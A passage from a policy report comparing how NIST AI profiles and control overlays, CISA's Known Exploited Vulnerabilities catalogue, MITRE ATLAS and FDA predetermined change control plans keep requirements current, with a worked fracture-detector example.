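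The selection of controls matters more, because six of the eleven samples lie outside the moderate baseline, and an organisation that adopted the overlay would take on controls it could otherwise skip. One of them, SC-07(10), bears on the theft of model weights. It requires an organisation to stop information from leaving a system without permission and to test for such leaks. NIST adds that a deployed AI model can leak information through ordinary use, because an attacker may learn about its algorithms or training data from its answers. A security team that watches only for large file transfers would miss this. NIST leaves the organisation to decide how often to test, noting that the frequency may depend on how sensitive the data are and how critical the system is.

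NIST presents the list as incomplete. It names 48 more candidate controls, including access enforcement and automatic voltage controls, and invites suggestions for controls missing from the catalogue. The finished overlay could therefore be more demanding than the samples. If it follows their pattern, it will mostly explain how security teams should interpret their existing controls when the system is a model. That guidance would help a team new to AI, but it would be hard to enforce.

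### AI profiles and overlays since 2023

The first AI profile belongs to a different framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST released for voluntary use on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It covers a wider range of harms than cybersecurity. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists its four functions as govern, map, measure and manage. ChatGPT had come out only eight weeks earlier, so the framework offered little guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content.

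NIST filled that gap with a profile, leaving the framework's text unchanged. A presidential order of October 2023 gave the agency 270 days, and it published the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on the last day, 26 July 2024. The profile describes twelve risks, including confident false statements, help with making weapons, and breaches of copyright, and attaches about 200 suggested actions to the framework's existing subcategories. For example, where the framework calls for organisations to understand and document their legal obligations, the profile adds privacy and copyright law as they apply to generative systems.

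But NIST did not then revise the profile. By December 2026 it was more than two years old, and the evidence available when drafting began was more than three years old. Companies had started to use agents in the meantime, and NIST had lost much of the time it saved by drafting quickly.

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It is organised around three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each subject, it gives proposed priorities and considerations under the subcategories of the framework's core. Megas and colleagues deliberately left AI undefined so that the text would stay useful for longer.

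NIST started with a concept paper in February 2025, and more than 6,500 people joined the group advising on the profile. NIST released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted comments until 30 January 2026. It received over 1,400 comments, including those from a January workshop, and held three more online sessions in April and May. In November, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments" and showed no later draft, though NIST had planned one for 2026.

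The overlays are also behind schedule. On 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper proposing overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the target to the quarter ending in June 2026 and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. On 2 December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered the outline for download but listed no draft overlay. The overlays for agents are last in the planned order of release, although participants in the January workshop had asked for more about agents.

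An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The Cyber AI Profile became the Cyber SI Profile, and on 20 October the overlays project changed its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. Only the terms changed, and NIST states that the change did not alter documents it had already issued. Old and new names are both in use for now. NIST's *Super intelligence*, a topic page that the agency revised on 30 September, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

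NIST is also revising that framework. It called the 2023 edition a living document and expected to review it formally by 2028, but the revision began earlier for a political reason. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST still described the revision as in progress.

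None of those deletions responds to a new capability or hazard. They could still affect documents built on the framework, because the Generative AI Profile's twelve risks include false information, harmful bias and environmental damage. Meanwhile, in April 2026 NIST released a concept note for another profile of the framework, on AI in critical infrastructure.

### How long a layer takes

These projects, and two others at NIST, allow a rough comparison of speed.

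| Document | Starting point | Position reached | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 Release 5.2.0 | Presidential order, June 2025 | Final, August 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Generative AI Profile | Presidential order, October 2023 | Final, July 2024 | 9 months |
| AI control overlays | Concept paper, August 2025 | Outline only, December 2026 | Over 15 months so far |
| Cyber AI Profile | Concept paper, February 2025 | Comments under review, November 2026 | 21 months so far |
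| Semiconductor manufacturing profile | First public draft, February 2025 | Second public draft, December 2026 | 21 months between drafts |
| Guide to writing community profiles | Public draft, February 2024 | Comments under review, June 2026 | 27 months so far |

The Cyber AI Profile has already taken longer than the 18 months of what was once ISO's fastest track. NIST's profiles and overlays don't need votes from national delegations, so the delay must have another cause, and consultation is a likely one. NIST published *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) about sixteen months after the profile's first workshop.

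The two finished documents, the Generative AI Profile and Release 5.2.0, both had presidential deadlines. Two cases are too few to show that the deadlines made the difference, and Release 5.2.0 was small enough that it might have been quick without one. But the Generative AI Profile was broad and covered contested subjects, and NIST still had time to publish a draft and take comments. Separating a layer from the core allows it to be written quickly, but that seems to happen only when someone with authority sets a deadline.

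AI may speed up some of the work of creating profiles. Vance (2026), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis*, reports that NIST has drafted a guide to using AI for analysis and profiles under the Cybersecurity Framework. With AI, an organisation could take only days to compare its practices with the framework's core. AI would help less with a community profile, because the slow part is getting thousands of people to agree on priorities.

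### Do profiles change what organisations do?

There is little evidence either way. The best official attempt to find out concerned the Cybersecurity Framework itself. In February 2022, when the framework was eight years old, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the 16 sectors that the government counts as critical infrastructure. The agencies responsible for only three of the sectors had determined how widely organisations used the framework. Those responsible for four more had taken first steps, and those responsible for the other nine had taken none. For 11 of the 16 sectors, the agencies could not identify any sector-wide improvement from using the framework.

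Those figures make it difficult to argue for AI profiles by citing the framework's success, as people often do. They do not show that the framework failed, since an agency that never measured adoption could hardly report its effects. A fair test would need a comparison like Bennear's for toxic chemicals, but no register of AI security failures exists to base it on.

There is better evidence on the legal force of profiles and overlays, because laws are public. NIST describes its profiles as voluntary, and organisations can ignore the AI overlays, but states and courts can still give such documents weight. In 2018 Ohio gave businesses a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to the Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 or another listed framework. When a new edition of a framework appears, businesses have a year to conform to it.

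Texas went further with a law that took effect on 1 January 2026. A company that the state accuses of breaking its AI rules has a defence if it found the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. Because the law refers to the most recent version, the legal test can change when NIST publishes a new profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature. Buyers often fix the edition instead, as the US Defense Department did when it held contractors to an older edition of a related NIST standard.

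*NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could similarly come to treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark for diligence, although it binds nobody. That may well happen, but it is a prediction about a draft. It also raises a question of accountability, because if a court uses a profile to decide whether a company was careless, suggestions become something close to law, even though the people who commented on them thought they were discussing advice.

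This may be why some industries insist on the voluntary label. When NIST (2026) issued the second draft of the semiconductor profile on 2 December 2026, it listed three significant changes made in response to comments, one of which was to clarify that the profile is voluntary and not regulatory.

### What layers multiply and inherit

Layering saves work. The AI overlays reuse an existing control for access rights, AC-06, and explain that its rule of giving each user the fewest rights necessary also applies to AI agents and automated services. An organisation that follows SP 800-53 already has staff, records and auditors for that control. A separate AI security standard would have required its own, and organisations would have had to reconcile the two standards.

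However, each new profile or overlay gives organisations more to read. The agenda for NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) listed eight other AI and cybersecurity projects at the agency, including the AI Risk Management Framework, a profile for secure software development and work on the identities of agents. NIST expects organisations that use several types of AI to combine several overlays. A chipmaker has both a semiconductor profile and a general manufacturing profile to consider, and NIST had to refine the relationship between the two in the second draft of the semiconductor profile. Large companies can pay people to keep track of all this, but workshop participants wanted more practical help for smaller organisations, among others.

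Each layer also depends on the ones below it. In its outline, NIST assumes that an organisation has already implemented the whole moderate baseline of nearly 300 controls and enhancements. If it has not, the AI additions rely on safeguards that are missing. The moderate baseline may also be too low for a leading AI developer, because the theft of its most capable model could cause the kind of severe damage that the high rating is meant for. NIST asked for comments on its choice to assume the moderate baseline and intends to revisit it.

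A gap in the core is harder to fix with a profile or overlay. The Cybersecurity Framework is about protecting information and systems, and Megas and colleagues limit their profile to cybersecurity. Suppose an agent misunderstands its task and deletes a company's records, using access it properly holds. Narrower access rights would limit the damage and good backups would help with recovery, but much of the core would do little to prevent the mistake, because there was no attacker or break-in. The AI Risk Management Framework does cover unreliable behaviour, so the company needs a second framework, with its own profiles.

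Pressure to write text that lasts can affect profiles and overlays as well as the core. According to NIST's account of the January workshop, participants asked it to keep the Cyber AI Profile from being too specific, so that the profile would stay useful as technology changed. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time among the main themes. Yet participants also wanted worked examples, use cases and more on agents. The profile exists because the core is too general, so if the profile avoids specifics, the overlays have to supply them. The overlays' sample controls leave most of those specifics to the organisation, so a company could follow all three layers and still have to decide how often to test whether its model leaks.

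The detail that does exist can fall behind the taxonomy it relies on. NIST built the overlay outline by matching controls to numbered attacks in the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft of the next edition, with a new index of attacks on agents, and invited comments until 18 December. The overlay based on the 2025 edition had not yet reached a first public draft. If NIST updated the taxonomy continuously, as some security lists are updated, readers would learn about new attacks sooner, but NIST would still have to decide which controls each attack calls for.

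## When does a continuously updated document work?

If NIST updated its taxonomy of attacks every week, security teams would be better informed but would have no new obligations. By contrast, since 2021 the US government has kept a list of security flaws, and civilian federal agencies must deal with each new entry within a set number of days. The order behind the list remained in force for more than four years while the list grew past 1,600 entries.

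People describe several kinds of document as "living". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) calls its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue a "living list", which grows one entry at a time under a fixed rule. The HTML standard, which defines the language of web pages, is a living text because its editors change the requirements themselves, often several times a week. NIST also uses the word for its AI Risk Management Framework, as do several AI companies for their own safety frameworks. In these last cases, "living" amounts to a promise to update the document, and readers can't tell in advance what would trigger an update or when.

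### A standing order and a growing list

Attackers often get into computer systems through vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or hardware. There are far too many to fix all at once, but attackers had used fewer than 4% of them, according to *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that CISA issued in November 2021. The directive created a catalogue of flaws that attackers were known to have used, and required civilian federal agencies to fix each one by the date given in its entry.

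CISA lists a flaw if it meets three criteria. It must have a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) register, there must be reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there must be a clear remedy, such as an update from the vendor. CISA aims to add an entry within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, which leaves no time for a vote or public comments. It removes an entry only if the vendor's update does more harm than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has solved the problem.

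Under the 2021 directive, agencies normally had two weeks to apply the remedy for a flaw, or six months if the flaw was numbered before 2021. CISA granted no waivers. An agency that could not meet the deadline had to take the affected product off its network.

SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026) reports that the catalogue had 1,484 entries by the end of 2025. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 more by 27 November 2026, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the increase came after July. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines* gives a total of 1,814 in early December. Nobody had to renegotiate the agencies' duty for any of these additions.

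The delay is also short. Tenable, a security company, calculated in October 2025 that the median flaw took ten days to reach the catalogue. With the two-week deadline added, agencies had to act within about a month, whereas the evidence behind an ordinary ISO standard is years old. Attackers are still quicker. According to CISA's directive, 42% of exploited flaws are used on the day of disclosure, and a flaw can't enter the catalogue until somebody has tried to use it.

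### Did organisations repair listed flaws faster?

The most detailed independent study is *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024), written for the security ratings company Bitsight. It used internet scans of 1.4 million organisations during 2023. The scans could detect 7,772 known flaws, of which 195 were in the catalogue. Many flaws were still open when the study ended, so Edwards estimated how long flaws lasted using survival analysis, which accounts for unfinished cases. Half of the detected catalogue flaws were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws.

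That difference overstates what the list achieved. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, against 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws faster anyway. Organisations fixed listed critical flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones, but they fixed listed and unlisted medium-severity flaws at almost the same speed. Even comparing flaws of the same severity doesn't separate the effect of the listing from the effect of the attacks that led to it, since security teams also hear about attacks from vendors and the news.

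Edwards also compared federal agencies with other organisations, which is more informative because anyone could read the list but only the agencies had to follow it. Agencies were 63% more likely to meet the deadline, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations 34.2%. There were no figures from before the directive, so some of the gap may exist because agencies already had better monitoring. Overall, organisations fixed only 40% of listed flaws by the deadline.

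In 2023, CISA reported that the share of catalogue flaws left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72% at federal agencies and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used its scanning service but were under no federal order. This fits Edwards's finding that the duty has some effect beyond that of the list alone, although CISA was judging its own programme and the two groups differ in many other ways. According to a CISA figure reported by The Record, federal agencies' exposure through listed flaws reachable from the internet fell by 79% between fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

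*After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) cites more recent and less encouraging data from Verizon's annual report on data breaches, which drew on more than a billion detection records. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Security teams closed the cases they reached as quickly as before, but the number of cases had grown by 78%, so even an up-to-date list can grow faster than organisations can act on it.

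### The rule behind the list also aged

On 10 June 2026, CISA replaced BOD 22-01 with BOD 26-04, which also revokes an older order on internet-facing systems (ExecutiveGov), but the catalogue continues. CISA (2026) gave AI as one reason for the change, because AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attack.

Under the old rule, a listed flaw normally had the same deadline wherever it appeared. Now the deadline depends on four questions:

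- Is the machine exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in the catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate every step of using it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

An agency has three days to fix a catalogue flaw on an internet-facing machine if attackers can automate its use and it gives them total control, and in those cases it must also check whether somebody has already broken in. According to Tenable, the deadline is 14 days for a catalogue flaw on an internal machine if it gives only partial control and attackers can't automate its use. Other deadlines run up to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, and the least urgent flaws can wait until the machine's next major upgrade. When CISA tried the rule on data from one large agency, about 1% of cases fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait for an upgrade.

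The continuously updated part of the arrangement has grown. *BOD 26-04* (2026) explains that CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw, so each agency has to work out only whether its own machine is exposed. If CISA changes one of those answers, the deadline can change with it. But the 2021 rule for setting deadlines was ordinary fixed text, and it took four and a half years to replace. Continuously updating a list postpones the need to revise the rule behind it, but the rule can still go out of date.

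### Living texts and catalogues of attacks

In the HTML standard, the requirements themselves change continuously. Its maintainer, WHATWG, a group that browser makers founded in 2004, dropped version numbers in 2011. Anyone may propose a change, but it normally needs automated tests and the support of at least two browser makers. WHATWG keeps a permanent snapshot of the text after every edit, and twice a year it issues a review draft, which gives companies a fixed text for their patent commitments. Another body, W3C, kept publishing numbered editions until 2019, when it agreed to leave the standard to WHATWG.

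The HTML standard has no legal force and hardly needs any, because a browser that departs from it displays some pages wrongly, and its users complain or leave. A missing safety measure, by contrast, may cause no visible trouble for years. The companies that decide on changes to HTML also have to implement them, which is sensible for compatibility but would be a conflict of interest in a safety rule.

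MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, maintains two catalogues that fall between a list and a text. ATT&CK describes the techniques attackers use against ordinary computer systems, and ATLAS describes those used against AI. Each technique has a number, such as AML.T0051 for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read. MITRE publishes ATT&CK in numbered versions, usually two a year, and keeps the old ones available. When it reorganised the techniques in 2020, it had to supply conversion tables because so many products and reports used the old numbers.

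In October 2025 MITRE added more than a dozen techniques for attacking AI agents to ATLAS, but NIST has not yet published a draft of its overlays for agents. MITRE had the easier task, because it only had to describe the attacks, while NIST has to choose safeguards against them. Organisations don't have to respond to a new technique in ATLAS unless a contract or regulator requires it.

The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, came out in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. The team also published two shorter Key Updates between these editions because its chair, Yoshua Bengio, thought the field moved too fast for a single yearly report. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second, in November, covered safeguards. Readers still waited more than eight months for the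 first update. The experts have to weigh conflicting studies each time, so they can't add findings by a simple rule as CISA adds flaws.

| Document | What decides a change | How users refer to a fixed version | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEV catalogue | Evidence of exploitation, a CVE number and a remedy | Each entry has a date added and a due date | Civilian federal agencies |
| HTML standard | Support from browser makers, plus tests | A snapshot of every edit | Nobody by law, but browsers need to be compatible |
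| ATT&CK and ATLAS | MITRE's review of reported techniques | Numbered releases | Nobody, unless a contract or regulator says so |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The experts' judgement of the evidence | Dated editions and updates | Nobody |

Only the KEV catalogue combines frequent changes with a legal duty. This works because CISA decides each addition on a narrow factual question, using criteria it fixed in advance. If CISA had to decide every few days how much security is enough, agencies and software makers would have good reason to demand a say each time. The arrangement also needs a funded maintainer, dates or version numbers that let people check later what the rule was at a given time, and a duty that refers to the current list rather than copying it. NIST's small releases of SP 800-53 lack such a duty.

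### Objections

Auditors dislike texts that keep changing, because in June they may have to judge what an organisation did in March, under an earlier version. For a list, dating each entry largely solves this. An auditor can work out which flaws an agency had to fix on any given day, and this is easier to check than most requirements in a management standard. A continuously edited text is harder to audit even with snapshots, since one edit can change the meaning of several other passages. A safety regulator using such a text would probably have to name a snapshot every six or twelve months, which would lose some of the speed of continuous updating.

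Firms also need enough notice to prepare for changes. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, had planned to make its new rules on handling flaws mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After BOD 26-04, FedRAMP (2026) moved the date to 7 December 2026 and the end of the grace period to 7 March 2027. Services that don't comply by then lose their certification. Providers had less than six months to prepare. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), described the new patching deadlines as "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

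Additions to the list, however, are easier to handle than a change to the duty, which is what happened in the FedRAMP episode. An agency doesn't know which flaw will come next, but it knows it will have to install an update within days, and it can prepare staff and backups. Three days may still be too short for some systems. It makes sense to give generous notice of changes to the duty and very little notice of new entries.

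Critics have good evidence that a steady flow of small changes can escape scrutiny. The catalogue marks flaws that criminals use for ransomware, which locks up a victim's data for payment, and organisations fix those flaws about 2.5 times as fast as other flaws. In 2025 CISA added that mark to 59 existing entries without alerting anyone, according to Briefly's *CISA quietly updated ransomware flags on 59 flaws last year* (2026). The deadlines for fixing flaws also shifted. The 2021 directive set two weeks for newer flaws and allowed adjustments in cases of grave risk, but Edwards found that from early 2022 CISA mostly gave three weeks, for unclear reasons. In its 2023 figures, CISA described the deadlines as 15 and 25 days.

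A public log of every change, with a reason for each, would fix most of this with little effort. Outsiders can already download the whole catalogue and compare it with earlier copies. But they can see a change only after CISA has made it, so a continuously updated list will always offer less chance to object beforehand than a committee does.

The maintainer can also run out of money. On 15 April 2025 MITRE, which also runs the CVE register, warned that its government contract would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. A flaw needs a CVE number to enter the KEV catalogue, so if the numbering had stopped, the catalogue would soon have stopped growing. Agencies could then have fully complied with a list that no longer reflected what attackers were doing. KBY Technologies makes the related point that additions could slow because CISA works differently,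 not because there are fewer attacks.

Members of the CVE board responded by announcing an independent foundation to take over the register, and others have built alternatives. GCVE shows several catalogues of exploited flaws side by side, including one from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, with 32 entries, and KEVIntel, with more than 2,500. Backup lists are useful, but they differ in what they include, and a US agency's legal duty depends only on CISA's list. A law that relies on a continuously updated list should therefore fund the maintainer for several years and name a successor.

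### Which AI requirements could take this form?

A continuously updated document already works for ordinary flaws in AI software. On 18 November 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different AI models, in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog and gave federal agencies 14 days to fix it. The same approach would suit model files that contain hidden malicious code, because a laboratory can confirm that the code is there and the remedy is to delete the file.

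A continuously updated list is harder to apply to attacks on the models themselves. Suppose a regulator listed attacks that criminals had used against AI agents, and gave developers 14 days to block each new one or switch off the affected function. The list could use ATLAS's numbering, and including only attacks already in use would limit what other attackers could learn from it. But CISA also requires each entry to have a clear remedy, and no patch eliminates prompt injection. It is also harder to tell whether a model has been fixed than whether a server has been updated, because a model may resist an attack 99 times and fail on the next attempt.

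If an attack succeeds with probability p on each independent try, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance over 100 tries is about 63%. So before anyone could say that a developer had fixed an attack, the regulator would have to specify a success rate, a number of attempts and how far testers may reword the attack. Those decisions belong in the fixed rule, and people would argue about them, but probably only once every few years.

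A list of required tests involves more judgement than a list of facts, because people can disagree about whether passing a test shows that a model is safe enough. The maintainer could fix some criteria in advance, such as adding a test only after two independent teams have reproduced its results, and retiring it once it no longer distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. It would have to publish the names of the tests but keep the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. Regulators could then change the tests without revising the duty to run them, though the maintainer would need more expertise and closer oversight than one who keeps a list of facts.

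Any such list also depends on the regulator knowing what developers have found. Under BOD 26-04, a deadline can start when an agency records a flaw on one of its own machines, even if the flaw is not in the catalogue. Sistany argues that this works because agencies' scanning tools already report to a dashboard that CISA can see. Without such an independent record, organisations have an incentive to look for fewer flaws, because their duty to act begins only when they know about one. Software vendors send no equivalent record to any authority, so a regulator that set deadlines for AI attacks would first need a way to receive developers' test results before the developers could edit them.

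## How do medical device regulators deal with products that keep changing?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI medical devices before anyone may sell them, so it already receives developers' test results. But each review covers only one version of the device, and developers usually keep changing their software afterward. FDA therefore has to decide which later changes it needs to review, and in 2022 Congress let it approve some of them before the developer makes them.

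By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most read medical images or are used in cardiology or neurology. Most also reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk.

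### Why retraining fits the old rule badly

A company with a 510(k) device must apply again before making any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or a major change to its intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a new application.

Requiring an application for changes that affect a device's effectiveness works well for a pump, because engineers seldom replace the motor and a replacement is obvious. Retraining a model on new data changes a very large number of its internal values at once. Retraining is usually meant to make the device more accurate, which affects its effectiveness, so the most useful updates are the most likely to need an application.

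*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) examined all 168 of these devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found that the 510(k) route took a median of 151 days from submission to clearance. At that pace, a company that retrained its model every quarter would be filing its next application before it received a decision on the last one. The FDA has a shorter application, the special 510(k), for some changes to a maker's own product, but only 20 of the 159 devices cleared by 510(k) that year used it.

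*AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI after approval, notes that devices on the market are generally locked, meaning that companies don't change the model. A locked model can still get worse as hospitals buy new scanners and treat different patients. Rules that protect patients from harmful updates can therefore also block updates that would help them.

### Approving changes in advance

FDA first proposed reviewing planned changes to a device in advance in an April 2019 discussion paper. Congress gave this approach a firm legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (U.S. Code, *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*). Under that section, a company needs no new application for a change that is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that FDA approved or cleared along with the device.

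The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot rely on later improvements to meet that standard. A 510(k) device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate after the changes. FDA may require a plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

Section 515C also requires a company that uses an updated device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version FDA reviewed. Without this rule, each new product could differ slightly from an updated version that no regulator had examined, and the differences could accumulate over several generations. Once FDA clears the updated version in a later application, that version can also serve as a predicate.

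FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes a plan with three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing and validating them, and an assessment of their impact. The previous edition (2024) has the same structure and explains each part at length.

The description of modifications lists each planned change. FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. A company might plan to retrain on more data to improve accuracy, support another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. The company has to state whether software or staff will carry out the update and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

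The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must be kept from the model's developers and should generally come from different sites than the training data. The company sets the pass marks in advance. If an update has an unresolved failure, the company commits to recording the failure and not releasing the update.

In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias. It then does the same for all the changes together, because two updates that are harmless separately might interact badly.

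Unlike FDA's guidance, an authorised plan is binding, and it has much more force than any of NIST's profiles. If a company departs from the plan, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek its seizure or an injunction.

### Three updates to a fracture detector

Suppose a company sells software that marks wrist fractures on X-rays of adults. The figures in this example are invented. Sensitivity is the share of broken wrists the software marks, and specificity is the share of unbroken wrists it leaves unmarked.

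The company's plan allows it to retrain the model on new X-rays of adult wrists. The retrained model must then reach specified minimum scores on a sequestered test set of 1,000 patients with fractures and 3,000 without. A fifth of each group had their X-rays taken on portable machines, which give poorer images. The minimum scores are lower for subgroups than for patients overall. Every subgroup not shown in the table passes.

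| Measure | Floor | Original | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all patients | 90% | 92% | 94% | 95% |
| Specificity, all patients | 85% | 88% | 89% | 90% |
| Sensitivity, portable machines | 87% | 90% | 91% | 84% |
| Specificity, portable machines | 82% | 86% | 87% | 88% |

Update A passes. The company releases it, revises the labelling, tells its users and keeps the test records. It sends FDA no application.

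Update B finds more fractures than Update A overall, but it fails because it finds 168 of 200 fractures on portable machines, where the original found 180. Without a floor for that subgroup, the better overall score would have hidden the decline. The company has to record the failure and keep Update B off the market.

Now suppose the company retrains the model to read children's X-rays as well, and it scores 96% on both measures. This third update is outside the plan because FDA authorised the software only for adults, so the company needs a new application however good the results are. FDA applies the same rule in its own hypothetical examples. Under a plan, a company may retrain software that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it does this better, but the company needs a new application if the software will also detect collapsed lungs.

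The table doesn't show whether the floor applies to the measured sensitivity or to its whole confidence interval. Update A found 182 of 200 fractures on portable machines, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 94%, so the true sensitivity could be just below the floor. If the plan had required the whole interval to be above 87%, Update A would have failed too. Two companies can therefore publish the same floor and work to quite different standards, which is why FDA asks for the statistical tests in advance as well as the pass marks.

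Small losses can also add up. If a plan allowed each version to be one percentage point less sensitive than the version before, then after five updates the device could be five points less sensitive than the one FDA reviewed. FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the most recent version. If the same one-point margin applies to both comparisons, the total loss can never exceed one point.

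A sequestered test set becomes less reliable the more often a company uses it. If a model that deserves to fail has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tries 20 such models independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. FDA asks companies how they will guard against this when they reuse test data. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final guidance clarified that a company may test again after a failure if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. That is reasonable when, for example, a file was corrupted, but the company investigates the cause itself.

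A plan like this is easier to check than most requirements in this report. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether Update B passed. However, FDA doesn't normally see those records before the update reaches patients, and it doesn't intend to review the adequacy of past updates when the company next applies. It would have to find a problem through an inspection, a complaint or a report of harm.

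### How many devices have plans?

Few companies have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The 2025 study of devices authorised in 2024 found plans for a much higher share, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile. If both were right, only 15 of the other 626 devices in the larger study would have had a plan, even though FDA authorised many of those after publishing its final guidance. The studies probably used different definitions of "AI-enabled device" or of "plan". In both studies, at least five in six devices had no plan.

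The reasons are uncertain, and Dabek and colleagues refer to unidentified barriers. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray pointed out that a plan takes substantial work at the start and questioned whether it would make later changes faster. They also thought FDA's reliance on individual advice before an application might produce inconsistent answers and discourage some companies. Baumhardt regretted that a company can use a special 510(k) to amend a plan but not to add a first plan to an existing device.

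AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, made a more basic complaint, calling FDA's guidance "inconsistent with the statutory authority" for such plans, according to BioWorld. The statute is broader than the guidance in places. Section 515C doesn't limit the number of modifications, for example, or require a four-part protocol. But Congress let FDA decide whether to approve each plan, and it is hard to see how reviewers could judge an open-ended one.

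Public documents show only part of what FDA authorised. Dabek and colleagues checked them for four elements and found a list of modifications for 90% of the plans, a modification protocol for 83%, a scheme for notifying users for 74% and an impact assessment for 72%. All four appeared for 72%, so the documents for about a dozen of the 43 plans lacked at least one. Of the notification schemes, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions and 18% used release notes.

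A summary can also count as reporting an element without giving the details, for example by mentioning a protocol but not its pass marks. The 2025 study found that only 29% of device summaries reported both sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% reported patients' race or ethnicity. Some devices don't make yes-or-no findings, so they had no reason to report sensitivity and specificity. Still, an outsider often couldn't reconstruct even the "Original" column of the fracture table, let alone check an update against it.

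Neither study counted the updates that companies later made. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes one update that the maker of Fibresolve made under its plan. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity endpoints as the original. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets, and the company had to confirm that subgroups did no worse than under the previous version. This is very close to the fracture example, so the mechanism can work as intended for a device with one measurable task.

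### Pre-determined changes in Europe and the UK

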